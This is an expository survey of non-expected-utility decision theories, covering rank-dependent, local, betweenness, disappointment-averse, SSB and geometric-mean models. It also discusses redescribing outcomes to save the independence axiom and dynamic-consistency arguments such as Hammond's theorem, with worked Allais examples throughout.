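Buchak's u has a further attraction for other philosophers, who think that utility measures something that exists before any choice, such as strength of desire. With r(0.6) = 0.5, u can match the preference differences of the person for whom every euro is an equal improvement but who values 50 euros the same as a 0.6 chance of 100. The utility function in expected utility theory cannot match them. But the theorem does not guarantee that Buchak's u will, since its axioms concern only choices between acts.

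Buchak argues that agents like Bob can be rational because beliefs and desires do not determine how to pursue one's goals under risk. Two people may agree on the probability and value of each outcome, yet one may put more weight on securing a good minimum and the other on keeping a high maximum possible. Expected utility theory allows only averaging, and Buchak argues that its defenders must explain why everyone should adopt that strategy. The representation theorem does not explain this, because it shows what follows from the unrestricted axiom, not why a rational agent must accept it. The main argument critics give for the axiom is that agents like Bob will make plans they later abandon.

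## Theories with no single utility function on outcomes

A rank-dependent agent uses the same utility function for every lottery and departs from expected utility only in how it weights the steps between outcomes. In other theories that drop independence, an agent may have a different utility function at each lottery, several utility functions at once, or preferences that no function V represents.

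### Local utility functions

*Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom* (Machina 1982) assumes that a function V represents an agent's preferences and is differentiable in the probabilities. V is then approximately linear in the probabilities near any lottery P. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so the agent ranks small changes from P as an expected-utility maximizer would, using what Machina calls the *local utility function* at P.

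Consider an agent with V(P) = E_P[u] + (E_P[r])², where u and r are two functions on outcomes and E_P[u] is the expected value of u under P. If replacing P with Q changes the two expected values by Δu and Δr, then

V(Q) − V(P) = Δu + 2E_P[r]·Δr + (Δr)².

When Q is close to P, the last term is negligible. The rest is the change in the expected value of

U_P(x) = u(x) + 2E_P[r]·r(x),

which is therefore the local utility function at P. It changes with P because E_P[r] does.

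Let u assign 0, 0.8 and 1 to nothing, 1 million and 5 million, and let r assign 0 to nothing and 1 to either prize. E[r] is then the chance of winning anything. For the four Allais lotteries, this gives:

| | V | E[r] | Local utilities of nothing, 1m, 5m | Position of 1m between nothing and 5m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.8 | 1 | 0, 2.8, 3 | 0.933 |
| Q | 1.792 | 0.99 | 0, 2.78, 2.98 | 0.933 |
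| P′ | 0.100 | 0.11 | 0, 1.02, 1.22 | 0.836 |
| Q′ | 0.110 | 0.10 | 0, 1, 1.2 | 0.833 |

Going from P to Q, or from P′ to Q′, moves a 0.10 chance from 1 million to 5 million and a 0.01 chance from 1 million to nothing. An expected-utility maximizer favors this change only if the utility of 1 million is less than 10/11 (about 0.91) of the way from the utility of nothing to the utility of 5 million. The utility of 1 million is above that threshold at P but not at P′, so the agent prefers P to Q and Q′ to P′.

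Local utility functions also determine how the agent compares distant lotteries, because a large change can be broken into a series of small ones. Machina uses this to extend several theorems of expected utility theory. An agent always prefers shifting probability to better outcomes if and only if every local utility function is increasing. It always dislikes spreading out a lottery's payoffs without changing their average if and only if every local utility function is concave. One agent is more risk-averse than another if and only if its local utility functions are everywhere more concave. In the example, u and r are increasing and concave and r is never negative, so the agent is risk-averse everywhere even though it violates independence.

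A local utility function changes when risks change a lot, as Bardsley (1993) notes in *Local utility functions*, so results that apply one utility function to very different lotteries no longer hold. Kenneth Arrow pointed out one such result for people who maximize expected utility. If someone faces a small chance of a loss and the loss becomes slightly larger, the reduction in its probability that makes up for this is proportional to the probability itself. Arrow thought this could help in weighing the probability of a nuclear accident against its severity. The proportionality fails for a general smooth V.

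Machina recovers a weaker prediction by assuming that local utility functions become more concave as lotteries get better. Indifference curves then *fan out* across the triangle of lotteries, as they do for the agent above, and the reduction grows less than in proportion to the probability. Fanning out also accounts for the common consequence and common ratio effects.

Fanning out also implies that the measured utility curve depends on the probability the experimenter uses. Suppose an experimenter always offers a chance p of the better of two reference amounts, and uses each answer as a reference amount in later questions. Expected utility theory predicts the same utility curve for every p, while fanning out predicts a higher curve for a higher p. Karmarkar found higher curves for higher p in 1974, but in only four subjects, one of whom fitted the pattern imperfectly. McCord and de Neufville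 later found that most people's curves for p = 1/4 lay below their curves for p = 1/2, as fanning out predicts, but the curves for p = 3/4 lay above those for p = 1/2 only as often as below.

Machina argues that giving up independence does not make utility any less cardinal, since the preference function V over lotteries is ordinal with or without the axiom, and each local utility function is unique up to positive affine transformation. This is correct for each lottery taken separately, but the ratios of utility differences between outcomes now depend on the lottery. The utility of a million therefore has no single position between the utilities of nothing and 5 million.

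We also can't treat the u in the formula for V as the agent's real utility function. If we subtract 0.2·r from u and then add 0.1 to r, every V rises by 0.01 and the preferences stay the same. But the new u assigns 0, 0.6 and 0.8 to the three outcomes, which puts a million 75% of the way from the lowest value to the highest, instead of 80%. We could rule this out by requiring r to be 0 for nothing, but that requirement only selects the local utility function at "nothing for certain".

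### Utilities that depend on the value of the lottery

*Betweenness* theories keep the part of independence that makes indifference curves straight, but don't require the curves to be parallel. Part of their appeal comes from game theory. If an agent disliked mixtures of equally good options, it would prefer playing one of those pure strategies to mixing them, and the standard proof that games have a Nash equilibrium would fail.

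Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, derives a representation from betweenness together with a weak order, a best and a worst outcome, a continuity condition and a monotonicity condition. The value of a lottery with outcomes x1, …, xn and probabilities p1, …, pn is the number v that solves

p1·u(x1, v) + … + pn·u(xn, v) = v,

where u(x, v) is 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best, whatever v is. The formula is *implicit*, since v appears on both sides. An outcome has the same utility in any two equally good lotteries, but may have a different one in a better lottery.

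The derivation of the formula starts with the lottery that gives the best outcome with probability v and the worst otherwise. By betweenness, the indifference curve through this lottery is a straight line. The function u(x, v) is the utility function of a hypothetical expected-utility maximizer whose indifference curves are all parallel to that line. The original lottery has expected utility v, so every lottery on the line does too. Repeating this for each v gives one utility function per indifference curve. Each is unique up to positive affine transformation, and the transformation may vary continuously with v.

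For example, suppose a million has utility 0.8 + 0.15v, with nothing at 0 and 5 million at 1. If the chances of 1 million and 5 million are p and q, solving for v gives

v = (0.8p + q)/(1 − 0.15p).

The Allais lotteries P and Q are then worth 0.941 and 0.937, and P′ and Q′ are worth 0.089 and 0.100, so this agent also shows the Allais pattern.

This agent belongs to a special case, *weighted utility*, that Chew (1983), in *A Generalization of the Quasilinear Mean*, proposed partly to resolve the Allais paradox. Each outcome has a value and a positive weight, and a lottery's value is the average of its outcomes' values, with each probability multiplied by the outcome's weight. But these two sets of numbers represent the same preferences:

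| | Nothing | 1 million | 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values, first version | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Weights, first version | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Values, second version | 0 | 0.941 | 1 |
| Weights, second version | 1 | 0.85 | 1 |

A lottery worth V in the first version is worth 4V/(1 + 3V) in the second. This is an increasing function of V, but the second set of values is not an affine transformation of the first, even though both versions use the same formula. So weighted utility does not give outcomes a cardinal utility in the sense that expected utility and rank-dependent utility do.

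Dekel also constructs preferences that satisfy his axioms but have no differentiable V, so Machina's method does not apply to them. The theorems about risk still have counterparts. For lotteries over money, the agent prefers shifts towards larger amounts exactly when u(x, v) increases with x for every v, and is risk-averse if u(x, v) is concave in x for every v.

### Disappointment aversion

The agent again has a single cardinal utility if the utilities at different levels of v follow a simple enough pattern. In *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion* (Gul 1991), the agent has one utility function u and gives extra weight to disappointing outcomes, those no better than the lottery as a whole. The model multiplies their probabilities by 1 + β, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If β is 0, this is expected utility, and positive values of β correspond to choices like those in the Allais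 paradox.

The person for whom every euro is an equal improvement, but who values 50 euros the same as a 0.6 chance of 100, fits this theory with u equal to money and β = 0.5. The value of a chance p of 100 euros, with nothing otherwise, is

100p/(1 + 0.5(1 − p)),

which is 50 when p is 0.6. An even chance is worth 40.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020), in *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*, show how to measure u without knowing β. They look for preferences that never reverse when both options are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion. The person above prefers 50 euros for certain to a 0.55 chance of 100. But if we cut both probabilities to a tenth, the person prefers the 0.055 chance of 100, worth about 3.7 euros, to the 0.1 chance of 50, worth about 3.4. If the original chance of 100 is 0.5, no mixture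 reverses the preference, but any chance above 0.5 allows a reversal. The method therefore correctly places u(50) halfway between u(0) and u(100).

The same work removes the circularity from Gul's formula. If β is positive, the agent can calculate the sure amount that is as good as the lottery under each of the theory's local utility functions, and take the lowest. This makes disappointment aversion a case of *cautious expected utility*, in which an agent has a set of utility functions and values each lottery at its lowest sure equivalent. In general, the functions in the set need not come from a single u. The axiom behind this theory allows independence to fail only in favour of certainty. If a sure outcome is no better than a lottery, mixing both with a third lottery in the same proportion cannot make the mixture with the sure outcome better than the other.

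The evidence that betweenness theories describe people's choices is mixed. *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability* (1994) reports widespread violations of betweenness in experiments and rules out intransitive preferences as the cause. But in data from nine studies, Gul's theory added only one parameter to expected utility and fitted much better, as did two theories that distort probabilities.

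### Numbers for pairs of lotteries

All of these theories assume transitivity, so a V exists. Fishburn's *skew-symmetric bilinear* (SSB) theory, introduced in 1982, drops both transitivity and independence. It assigns a number φ(P, Q) to each pair of lotteries, and the agent prefers P to Q exactly when this number is positive. Skew-symmetry means that φ(Q, P) = −φ(P, Q). Bilinearity means that φ is linear in the probabilities of each lottery, so φ(P, Q) is the sum of p(a)·q(b)·φ(a, b) over every outcome a of P and b of Q.

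Brandl and Brandt (2017) explain in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* that preferences in this theory have a weighted utility representation if they are transitive. If they also satisfy independence, φ(P, Q) is the difference between the expected utilities of P and Q.

Without transitivity, preferences over lotteries can go in a circle even when the agent ranks the outcomes consistently. Suppose there are five prizes, with prize 5 the best and prize 1 the worst, and the agent prefers whichever of two independent lotteries is more likely to give the better prize. This is an SSB preference in which φ(a, b) is 1 whenever a is better than b. Compare these lotteries:

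- X gives prize 3 for certain;
- Y gives prize 4 with probability 0.6 and prize 1 otherwise;
- Z gives prize 5 with probability 0.4 and prize 2 otherwise.

Y beats X with probability 0.6, and X beats Z with probability 0.6. Z beats Y if Z gives prize 5, or if Z gives prize 2 and Y gives prize 1, which has probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. The agent therefore prefers Y to X, X to Z and Z to Y. No V can represent these preferences, because it would have to satisfy V(Y) > V(X) > V(Z) > V(Y).

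Still, φ carries more than ordinal information. According to *SSB utility theory* (1984), it is unique up to multiplication by a positive constant, so the ratio of φ(a, b) to φ(c, d) is meaningful. But we cannot generally read φ as a difference in utility. In the example, φ is 1 for prize 5 against prize 3, for prize 3 against prize 1, and for prize 5 against prize 1. If these were differences in utility, the last would be 2, the sum of the first two.

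An agent with circular preferences still has a best option if it can choose mixtures. Brandl and Brandt illustrate this with 100 delegates who vote on budget proposals. Proposal A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. If φ is the majority margin, the mixture with weights 1/6 on A, 1/6 on B and 2/3 on C ties with each proposal. Its margin against A, for instance, is 2/3 × 10 − 1/6 × 40 = 0. The minimax theorem from game theory guarantees that any finite set of options has a mixture that none of them beats.

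### Averaging over several utility functions

A group's preferences can also violate independence without being cyclic. Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality* (2022) describes a family of methods based on geometric means, including the Nash bargaining solution. In the version for lotteries, an agent has several utility functions, each with values between 0 and 1, and assigns them weights that add up to 1. The agent ranks lotteries by the weighted geometric mean of the functions' expected values. The functions could represent different people who decide together or competing concerns within one person.

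Suppose there are two functions with equal weight, and they assign 1 and 0.01 to outcome A and 0.01 and 1 to outcome B:

| | Expected value of first function | Expected value of second function | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| B for certain | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Coin flip between A and B | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.505 |

The agent strictly prefers the coin flip to either outcome. An expected-utility maximizer could not have this preference, because the average of two utilities cannot exceed both of them. Betweenness theories and SSB theory also exclude it, since they make a mixture of two equally good outcomes as good as each outcome. Rank-dependent utility excludes it too, because A and B have the same utility u, and any weighted average of the two equals that utility.

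For lotteries over A and B alone, the square of the geometric mean is

(0.01 + 0.99p)(1 − 0.99p),

where p is the chance of A. This is highest at p = 1/2 and falls off equally on both sides, so the agent always picks the lottery whose chance of A is closest to 1/2. The diner who wants an even chance of steak has exactly these preferences, so two utility functions, one favouring each dish, can explain choices that no single one could.

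These choices do not fully determine the two functions. Replacing 0.01 with 0.3, or with 0, would leave the ranking of lotteries over A and B unchanged. Lotteries over more outcomes would narrow the possibilities. Multiplying a function by a positive number never changes the ranking, but adding a constant can. If we add 0.5 to the first function, A scores about 0.12 and B about 0.71, so they no longer tie. Halving the function afterwards would bring its values back below 1 without changing the ranking. The zero point of each function can therefore affect the ranking, which it cannot do in expected utility theory.

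Local utility functions show how the agent balances the two. The logarithm of the geometric mean represents the same preferences, and its local utility function at lottery P is

½·u1(x)/E_P[u1] + ½·u2(x)/E_P[u2],

provided that both expected values are positive. Each function counts for more when P serves it badly. At the coin flip, A and B have the same local utility. At "A for certain", B's local utility is about 50 times A's, because the second function has an expected value of only 0.01.

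When all utilities are positive, by contrast, maximizing the geometric mean of *one* utility function over a lottery's outcomes is equivalent to maximizing the expected logarithm of that function, so it is still a form of expected utility. *Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?* notes that if some outcome has utility 0, any chance of it makes the mean 0, which violates continuity. It also violates independence, because mixing that outcome into any two lotteries makes them tie. Garrabrant's agent takes geometric means only across utility functions, and can violate independence even when every utility is positive. He defends this as fairness between the interests that the functions represent, and connects it with updateless decision-making.

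### What each theory keeps

| Theory | V on lotteries or acts | Utility on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | ordinal | one cardinal u |
| Rank-dependent utility | ordinal | one cardinal u, unless only the worst outcome counts |
| Maxmin expected utility | ordinal | one cardinal u, with a set of probabilities |
| Gul's disappointment aversion | ordinal | one cardinal u, with the parameter β |
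| Cautious expected utility | ordinal | a set of utility functions |
| Geometric rationality | ordinal | several utility functions, whose zero points matter |
| Weighted utility | ordinal | no single cardinal u; values can change if the weights change with them |
| Betweenness in general | ordinal | one cardinal function for each level of value |
| Machina's smooth preferences | ordinal | one cardinal function for each lottery |
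| Continuous weak order with no further axioms | ordinal | none |
| SSB theory | none in general | none in general; a number for each pair of outcomes, unique up to multiplication by a positive constant |

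## Restoring independence by describing outcomes more finely

One can keep the expected-utility rule and describe the outcomes more finely, rather than change the rule for valuing lotteries. Someone who seemed to violate independence when the theorist described outcomes too coarsely may then turn out to maximize expected utility over the finer outcomes.

### Two ways of getting nothing

In the Allais choices, let "nothing, after passing up a sure million" be a separate outcome with utility d, while ordinary nothing, 1 million and 5 million keep the utilities 0, 0.6 and 1. Only Q can lead to the new outcome.

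| | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| P | 0.6 |
| Q | 0.89 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.01d = 0.634 + 0.01d |
| P′ | 0.11 × 0.6 = 0.066 |
| Q′ | 0.10 |

This person prefers Q′ to P′ whatever d is, and prefers P to Q for every d below −3.4. Both of the usual choices now fit expected utility, because getting "nothing" in Q is a different outcome from getting "nothing" in Q′, so independence no longer connects the two choices. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, consider this defence of little value, since it preserves the axiom only by leaving it nothing to apply to.

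The choices determine neither d, which could be −4 or −4,000, nor the utility of a million. If that utility is m, the choices require only that m is below 10/11 and d is below 11m − 10. If m is 0.9, a d just below −0.1 is enough. If m is 0.6, the drop in utility from ordinary nothing to disappointed nothing must be more than three times the distance from nothing to 5 million, which is a large effect to attribute to disappointment.

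Further choices could narrow d down, provided it stays the same from one lottery to the next. Suppose we offer a sure million against lotteries that give nothing with probability q, 5 million with probability r, and a million otherwise. The two options are equally good when

r(1 − m) = q(m − d),

so the ratio of r to q must be the same in every such lottery. Someone who would just accept a 5% chance of nothing for a 95% chance of 5 million has a ratio of 19. They should then demand exactly a 19% chance of 5 million in return for a 1% chance of nothing. With m at 0.6, this puts d at −7.

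The agent who squares probabilities fails this test. With utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1, it is indifferent between the sure million and a lottery with a 22.5% chance of nothing and a 77.5% chance of 5 million, a ratio of about 3.4. But to accept a 1% chance of nothing, it needs a 17.3% chance of 5 million, a ratio of 17.3. No values of m and d fit both ratios, so restoring independence for this agent would require more than one kind of disappointed nothing.

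### Lotteries nobody could offer

Finding utilities that fit a few choices is easier than deriving them from axioms. The theorems need preferences over every lottery on the outcomes, so adding an outcome also adds every lottery that contains it. One of these lotteries gives "nothing, after passing up a sure million" for certain. This lottery is hard to make sense of, because the disappointment comes from losing a gamble, and someone who is certain to get nothing has no gamble to lose. Comparing this outcome with ordinary nothing is no easier, because a choice between those two would include no sure million to pass up.

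Independence now applies to such lotteries. If the person prefers P to the redescribed Q, they must keep that preference when the 0.89 chance of a million in both lotteries becomes a 0.89 chance of ordinary nothing. This change turns P into P′, and Q into a lottery with a 0.10 chance of 5 million, a 0.89 chance of ordinary nothing, and a 0.01 chance of the disappointment of having passed up a sure million, although no sure million was on offer. The person must therefore prefer P′ to this lottery. The formula also ranks P′ higher when d is below −3.4, but no experimenter could check this preference.

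Savage's system has the same problem. It requires a ranking of every assignment of outcomes to states, including the picnic example's refreshing swim far from any water. The philosopher John Broome calls this requirement the *rectangular field assumption*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that describing outcomes in more detail makes Savage's postulates more plausible but this assumption less plausible.

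Broome doubts that the problem is serious, because the expected-utility formula doesn't imply the assumption. A person could maximize expected utility without having any view on impossible acts. That is true, but without the assumption the theorems no longer guarantee that preferences determine the utilities, and the Allais choices show how little preferences may constrain them.

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory avoids the impossible options by ranking only propositions that the agent considers possible, including propositions about what the agent does. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. In place of independence, Jeffrey assumes an *averaging* condition, under which "A or B" ranks between A and B when A and B are incompatible.

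In the 1960s, Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for such preferences, using a further condition about equally likely propositions. But unless desirability is unbounded, the preferences may not determine the probabilities uniquely or desirability up to a positive affine transformation. Richard Bradley later restored uniqueness by adding "if … then" propositions to the ones the agent ranks. The strange options in the other theorems, though awkward, therefore help supply the rich set of comparisons that makes utility cardinal.

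### The parent's coin flip

People may care about how an outcome came about, as well as about feelings such as disappointment. Diamond (1967) raised a case of this kind against Harsanyi's axioms in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. Machina (1989) made a version of it well known in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. In Machina's version, a parent has two children and one treat that cannot be divided. The parent doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright.

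Like Garrabrant's agent, who prefers a coin flip to either of its outcomes, the parent cannot be maximizing expected utility if utility depends only on who gets the treat. The preference also violates the sure-thing principle:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss | older child | younger child |
| Give to the older child | older child | older child |
| Give to the younger child | younger child | younger child |
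| Reversed toss | younger child | older child |

The parent prefers the toss to giving the treat to the older child. Both options give the treat to the older child on heads, so independence requires the same preference if both give it to the younger child on heads instead. The parent would then have to prefer giving the treat to the younger child over the reversed toss, which is just as fair as the original.

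*Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even very weak requirements of fairness in advance conflict with independence. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) reports evidence that people actually have a preference for such fairness. In a laboratory experiment, people asked beforehand most often chose the option that was fair in advance.

Redescribing the outcomes easily reconciles the parent's preference for a toss with independence. Suppose "the older child gets the treat after a fair toss" and the matching outcome for the younger child each have utility 1, and either child getting the treat without a toss has utility 0. The toss then has the highest expected utility. But the rectangular field assumption requires the parent to rank an act under which the older child gets the treat "after a fair toss" however the coin lands.

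Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, trace both the coin flip and the Allais choices to a concern with what could have been. They extend Jeffrey's theory with propositions about what would have happened, and show that both sets of preferences can then maximize desirability without maximizing expected utility. They think Samuelson's argument that mutually exclusive outcomes cannot affect each other's value at best supports the view that only what actually happens matters. That view alone does not imply independence, and they reject both the view and independence as requirements of rationality.

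### When every lottery is its own outcome

Biased coins require even finer descriptions of outcomes. Suppose the parent always prefers the coin whose chance of favouring the older child is closest to 1/2, as the diner does with steak. A 60–40 toss is then worse than a fair one, so its outcomes must be described differently from those of a fair toss. The outcomes of a 61–39 toss must be described differently again, and so on until no two lotteries share an outcome.

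We could then also treat "having faced lottery P" as a single outcome, which choosing P brings about for certain, and set its utility to V(P). Every weak order that can be represented by some V, including the diner's, would then count as maximizing expected utility. The same redescription works with whole policies as outcomes, which matters for updateless procedures.

A utility function of this kind is only ordinal, like V itself, and calibration cannot make it cardinal. The parent would have to compare a 60–40 toss with, say, an even gamble between using a fair coin and giving the treat to the older child. But if only overall chances count, that gamble is a 75–25 toss, which is itself an outcome, so the parent would only be ranking two outcomes.

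Expected utility gets its cardinal information from outcomes that recur in many lotteries. In the Allais case, a million and 5 million still appeared in several lotteries, so the ratio test could find d or show that no single value of d would work. With each further distinction between outcomes, the lotteries have fewer outcomes in common. The theorist could also keep the stages separate and ask the parent to rank gambles over *methods* of allocating the treat. If those rankings satisfied the axioms, the utility of each method would be cardinal, but only because independence held for gambles over methods.

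### Which distinctions count

In 1968, Howard Raiffa complained about redescriptions of the Allais choices because "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky added that without limits on how one interprets outcomes, the theory is empty as both a description of choice and a norm. Samuelson defended independence but conceded that people could call his theory meaningless if he answered every counterexample by adding dimensions.

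The reply is that any theory needs some description of outcomes, and a description that omits what people care about will make consistent choices look inconsistent. In an example of Sen's, someone offered three pieces of cake takes the middle-sized one, but takes the smallest if the largest is removed. These choices look incoherent if the outcomes are just pieces of cake, but they make sense if the person is too polite to take the largest piece on offer.

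The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* also argues that a 1% chance of nothing means something different when one gives up a sure million to take it, but concludes from this that independence is too strong.

To limit how finely outcomes are described, Broome (1991) proposed in *Weighing goods* that theorists should distinguish two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice says that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. On Broome's principle, staying at home counts as two different outcomes, which would make his preferences non-circular, only if it is rational to prefer one to the other.

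Broome accepts the redescription of the Allais choices because a person who ends up with nothing really feels disappointment, even though what might have happened causes it. Fairness is harder, because giving the treat to one child may be unfair even if nobody feels anything. Broome answered that an outcome can include facts about what could have happened, just as a ship can be flammable without ever burning. He later gave up this treatment of fairness.

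Under his principle, what independence requires depends on what it is rational to care about. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, argues that this is unavoidable because, if rationality required only that preferences be consistent with one another, and people could distinguish any outcomes they liked, no pattern of practical choices would be irrational.

James Dreier would ask whether the person *actually* has a preference between the outcomes. If Maurice has never thought about cowardice, the fact that someone else could have had that reason does not stop his preferences from being circular. Philip Pettit would instead look for properties that the person wants or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin like Dreier's test best of the three, but doubt that it can settle the Allais case. Someone who says they would regret choosing Q has not said which outcomes the regret changes, or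 by how much.

It would also be inconsistent to attach regret to only one outcome. Suppose again that the prizes depend on a draw from 89 white balls, 10 red ones and 1 blue one. Someone who takes the sure million and sees a red ball also has reason for regret, because Q would have paid 5 million. If the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million are 0, 0.6 and 1, the regret is 0.4 for choosing P and drawing red, and 0.6 for choosing Q and drawing blue. The regrets are the same for P′ and Q′, so a person who minimizes the greatest possible regret chooses P and P′, which is not the Allais pattern. Baccelli and Mongin find that regret theories in general either satisfy the sure-thing principle and fail to produce the pattern, or produce it by assuming that separate draws determine the results of the two lotteries.

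Disappointment does better, because it compares an outcome with what the *same* lottery might have given. Take a simple rule that lowers the utility of each outcome by the amount, if any, by which it falls short of the lottery's expected utility:

| | Expected utility | Expected disappointment | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Q | 0.634 | 0.037 | 0.597 |
| P′ | 0.066 | 0.059 | 0.007 |
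| Q′ | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

This rule produces the Allais pattern without an enormous d. But "nothing" now has a utility of −0.634 in Q and −0.1 in Q′, and in general its utility is different for each expected utility. Over the original outcomes, the rule violates the sure-thing principle. Baccelli and Mongin found the same violation in a similar theory of David Bell's.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz still prefers to keep the expected-utility rule and put the constraints on the utility function. He notes that Richard Pettigrew has recast Buchak's theory in this way. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, call this approach "utterly unpractical" when applied to regret.

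For cardinality, the constraint matters more than whether we call the agent a violator of independence or an expected-utility maximizer who dislikes disappointment. On lotteries with two outcomes, the disappointment rule gives the same values as squaring the probability of the better outcome. The trade-off method uses only such lotteries, so it recovers the underlying utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1 under either description.

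## Whether violating independence leads to bad sequences of choices

An agent who violates independence does not maximize the expectation of any utility function, unless we redescribe the outcomes. This fact about representation doesn't settle whether the agent is doing anything wrong. Many defenders of expected utility also claim that a rational agent ought to satisfy independence. Their main argument is that agents who violate it make sequences of choices that are bad by their own standards.

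### A choice in two stages

Suppose the rank-dependent agent who squares probabilities has utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1 for nothing, 1 million and 5 million. It has a 0.89 chance of getting 1 million outright. Otherwise, it chooses between 1 million and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of 5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

Before the first stage, planning to take the million is equivalent to choosing the Allais lottery P, a million for certain. Planning to gamble is equivalent to choosing Q, since 0.11 × 10/11 is 0.10 and 0.11 × 1/11 is 0.01. P is worth 0.6 to the agent and Q about 0.592, so it plans to take the million. But if it reaches the second stage, a million is still worth 0.6 while the gamble is worth (10/11)², or about 0.826, so the agent would rather gamble.

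The outcome depends on how the agent deals with the conflict. A *naive* agent makes the best plan and drops it when its preference changes. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices, working backwards from the last one, and takes them into account when choosing now. A *resolute* agent, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in 1990, makes the best plan and carries it out.

| Agent | Plan at the start | Choice at the second stage | Resulting lottery | Value at the start |
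|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | take the million | gamble | Q | 0.592 |
| Sophisticated | gamble, as it foresees | gamble | Q | 0.592 |
| Resolute | take the million | take the million | P | 0.6 |

Someone could exploit the naive agent. If it starts with Q, it will pay a small fee to exchange Q for P. If it then reaches the second stage, it will pay again to exchange the million for the gamble. It ends up with Q again, but has paid one or two fees.

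The sophisticated agent avoids this trap, but it will pay to have the gamble removed before the first stage. Without the gamble it gets a million for certain, so it will pay any fee that keeps the utility of the remaining money above 0.592. It knows that it could keep the whole million by turning down the gamble later, but it also knows that it would take the gamble.

The agent may also refuse free information. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, considers someone who can choose between two mixtures either before or after learning how the first stage turned out. Our agent would rather choose before, because it would then pick P, while with the information it would end up with Q. Wakker shows that every violation of independence leads to some choice of this kind. His argument assumes that the agent can foresee what it will do later, but not that it approves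 in advance. It also assumes that the information changes nothing else the agent cares about.

### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond turned the conflict between plans and later choices into a derivation of independence. He published the theorem as Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, and restated its premises in Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*. They concern a rule that says which options are acceptable at every choice in a decision tree, and that always accepts at least one:

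- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule covers every finite tree that one can construct from the outcomes.
- *Consistency in subtrees.* At any point in a tree, the rule accepts the same options as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- *Consequentialism.* If two trees make the same lotteries available, the rule leads to the same lotteries in both.

The two-stage tree makes the same two options available as a direct choice between P and Q, in which the agent takes P. Consequentialism therefore requires the agent to end up with P in the tree too, which means taking the million at the second stage. But the agent gambles when choosing directly between a million and the gamble, so consistency requires it to gamble at the second stage and end up with Q. No rule can satisfy both requirements while keeping the agent's two direct preferences.

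Replacing these prizes with any P, Q and R gives the independence axiom. Other trees, in which the agent narrows a set of options before making a final choice, show that its choices must follow a single complete and transitive ranking. Conversely, any such ranking that satisfies independence meets all three premises. Lexicographic rankings like the death-averse agent's do so too, so Hammond needs a further premise about continuity to obtain an expected utility.

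The completeness in this result is weaker than it looks. In the discussion of a summary by Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Anthony DiGiovanni objected that this completeness concerns only how we can represent behaviour. If the rule allows either of two options, they count as equally good under the theorem, but an agent who found them incomparable and picked one arbitrarily would behave the same way.

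Later writers usually divide the argument differently. They call an agent *dynamically consistent* if it carries out the plan it ranked best at the start, and *consequentialist* if each choice depends only on what is still possible. Hammond's consistency premise is close to the second condition. He calls the premise "almost tautological", because someone who reaches a choice faces only the rest of the decision tree. If an earlier resolution matters, he wants the description of the outcomes to include whether the agent kept it.

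Hammond also admits that consequentialism becomes a tautology if outcomes can include anything, and would rather debate what outcomes should include. But this raises the same difficulty as redescribing the Allais choices, because the theorem excludes a given pattern of choices only after someone has fixed the list of outcomes.

Hammond's newer version, *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), starts from regret over mistakes that an agent could have recognized in advance, not regret over bad luck. An agent's preferences allow it to avoid such mistakes in every finite decision tree if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and a form of the sure-thing principle. The agent may revise its plans freely, since only its actual behaviour counts.

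### Paying for the same lottery

Gustafsson uses weaker premises. One is that an agent should never follow a plan if, from the agent's current position, another available plan leads to a prospect the agent prefers. Another is that having rational preferences cannot force anyone to violate a requirement of rationality. In the two-stage tree, the plan to gamble violates the first premise before the first stage, and the plan to take the million violates it after that stage.

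This argument does not apply to everyone with the Allais preferences. Someone who prefers P to Q, but is indifferent between a sure million and the 10/11 chance of 5 million, can carry out the better plan without any conflict. To cover such people, Gustafsson adapts an argument of Howard Raiffa's in which a coin decides which of the two Allais choices they face:

| | Free option | Option that costs a dollar |
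|---|---|---|
| Heads | Q | P |
| Tails | P′ | Q′ |

If a dollar is too little to change their preferences, they pay it whether the coin lands heads or tails. Before the toss, this plan gives a 5% chance of 5 million, a 50% chance of 1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, minus a dollar in every case. Taking the free options gives the same chances without losing the dollar.

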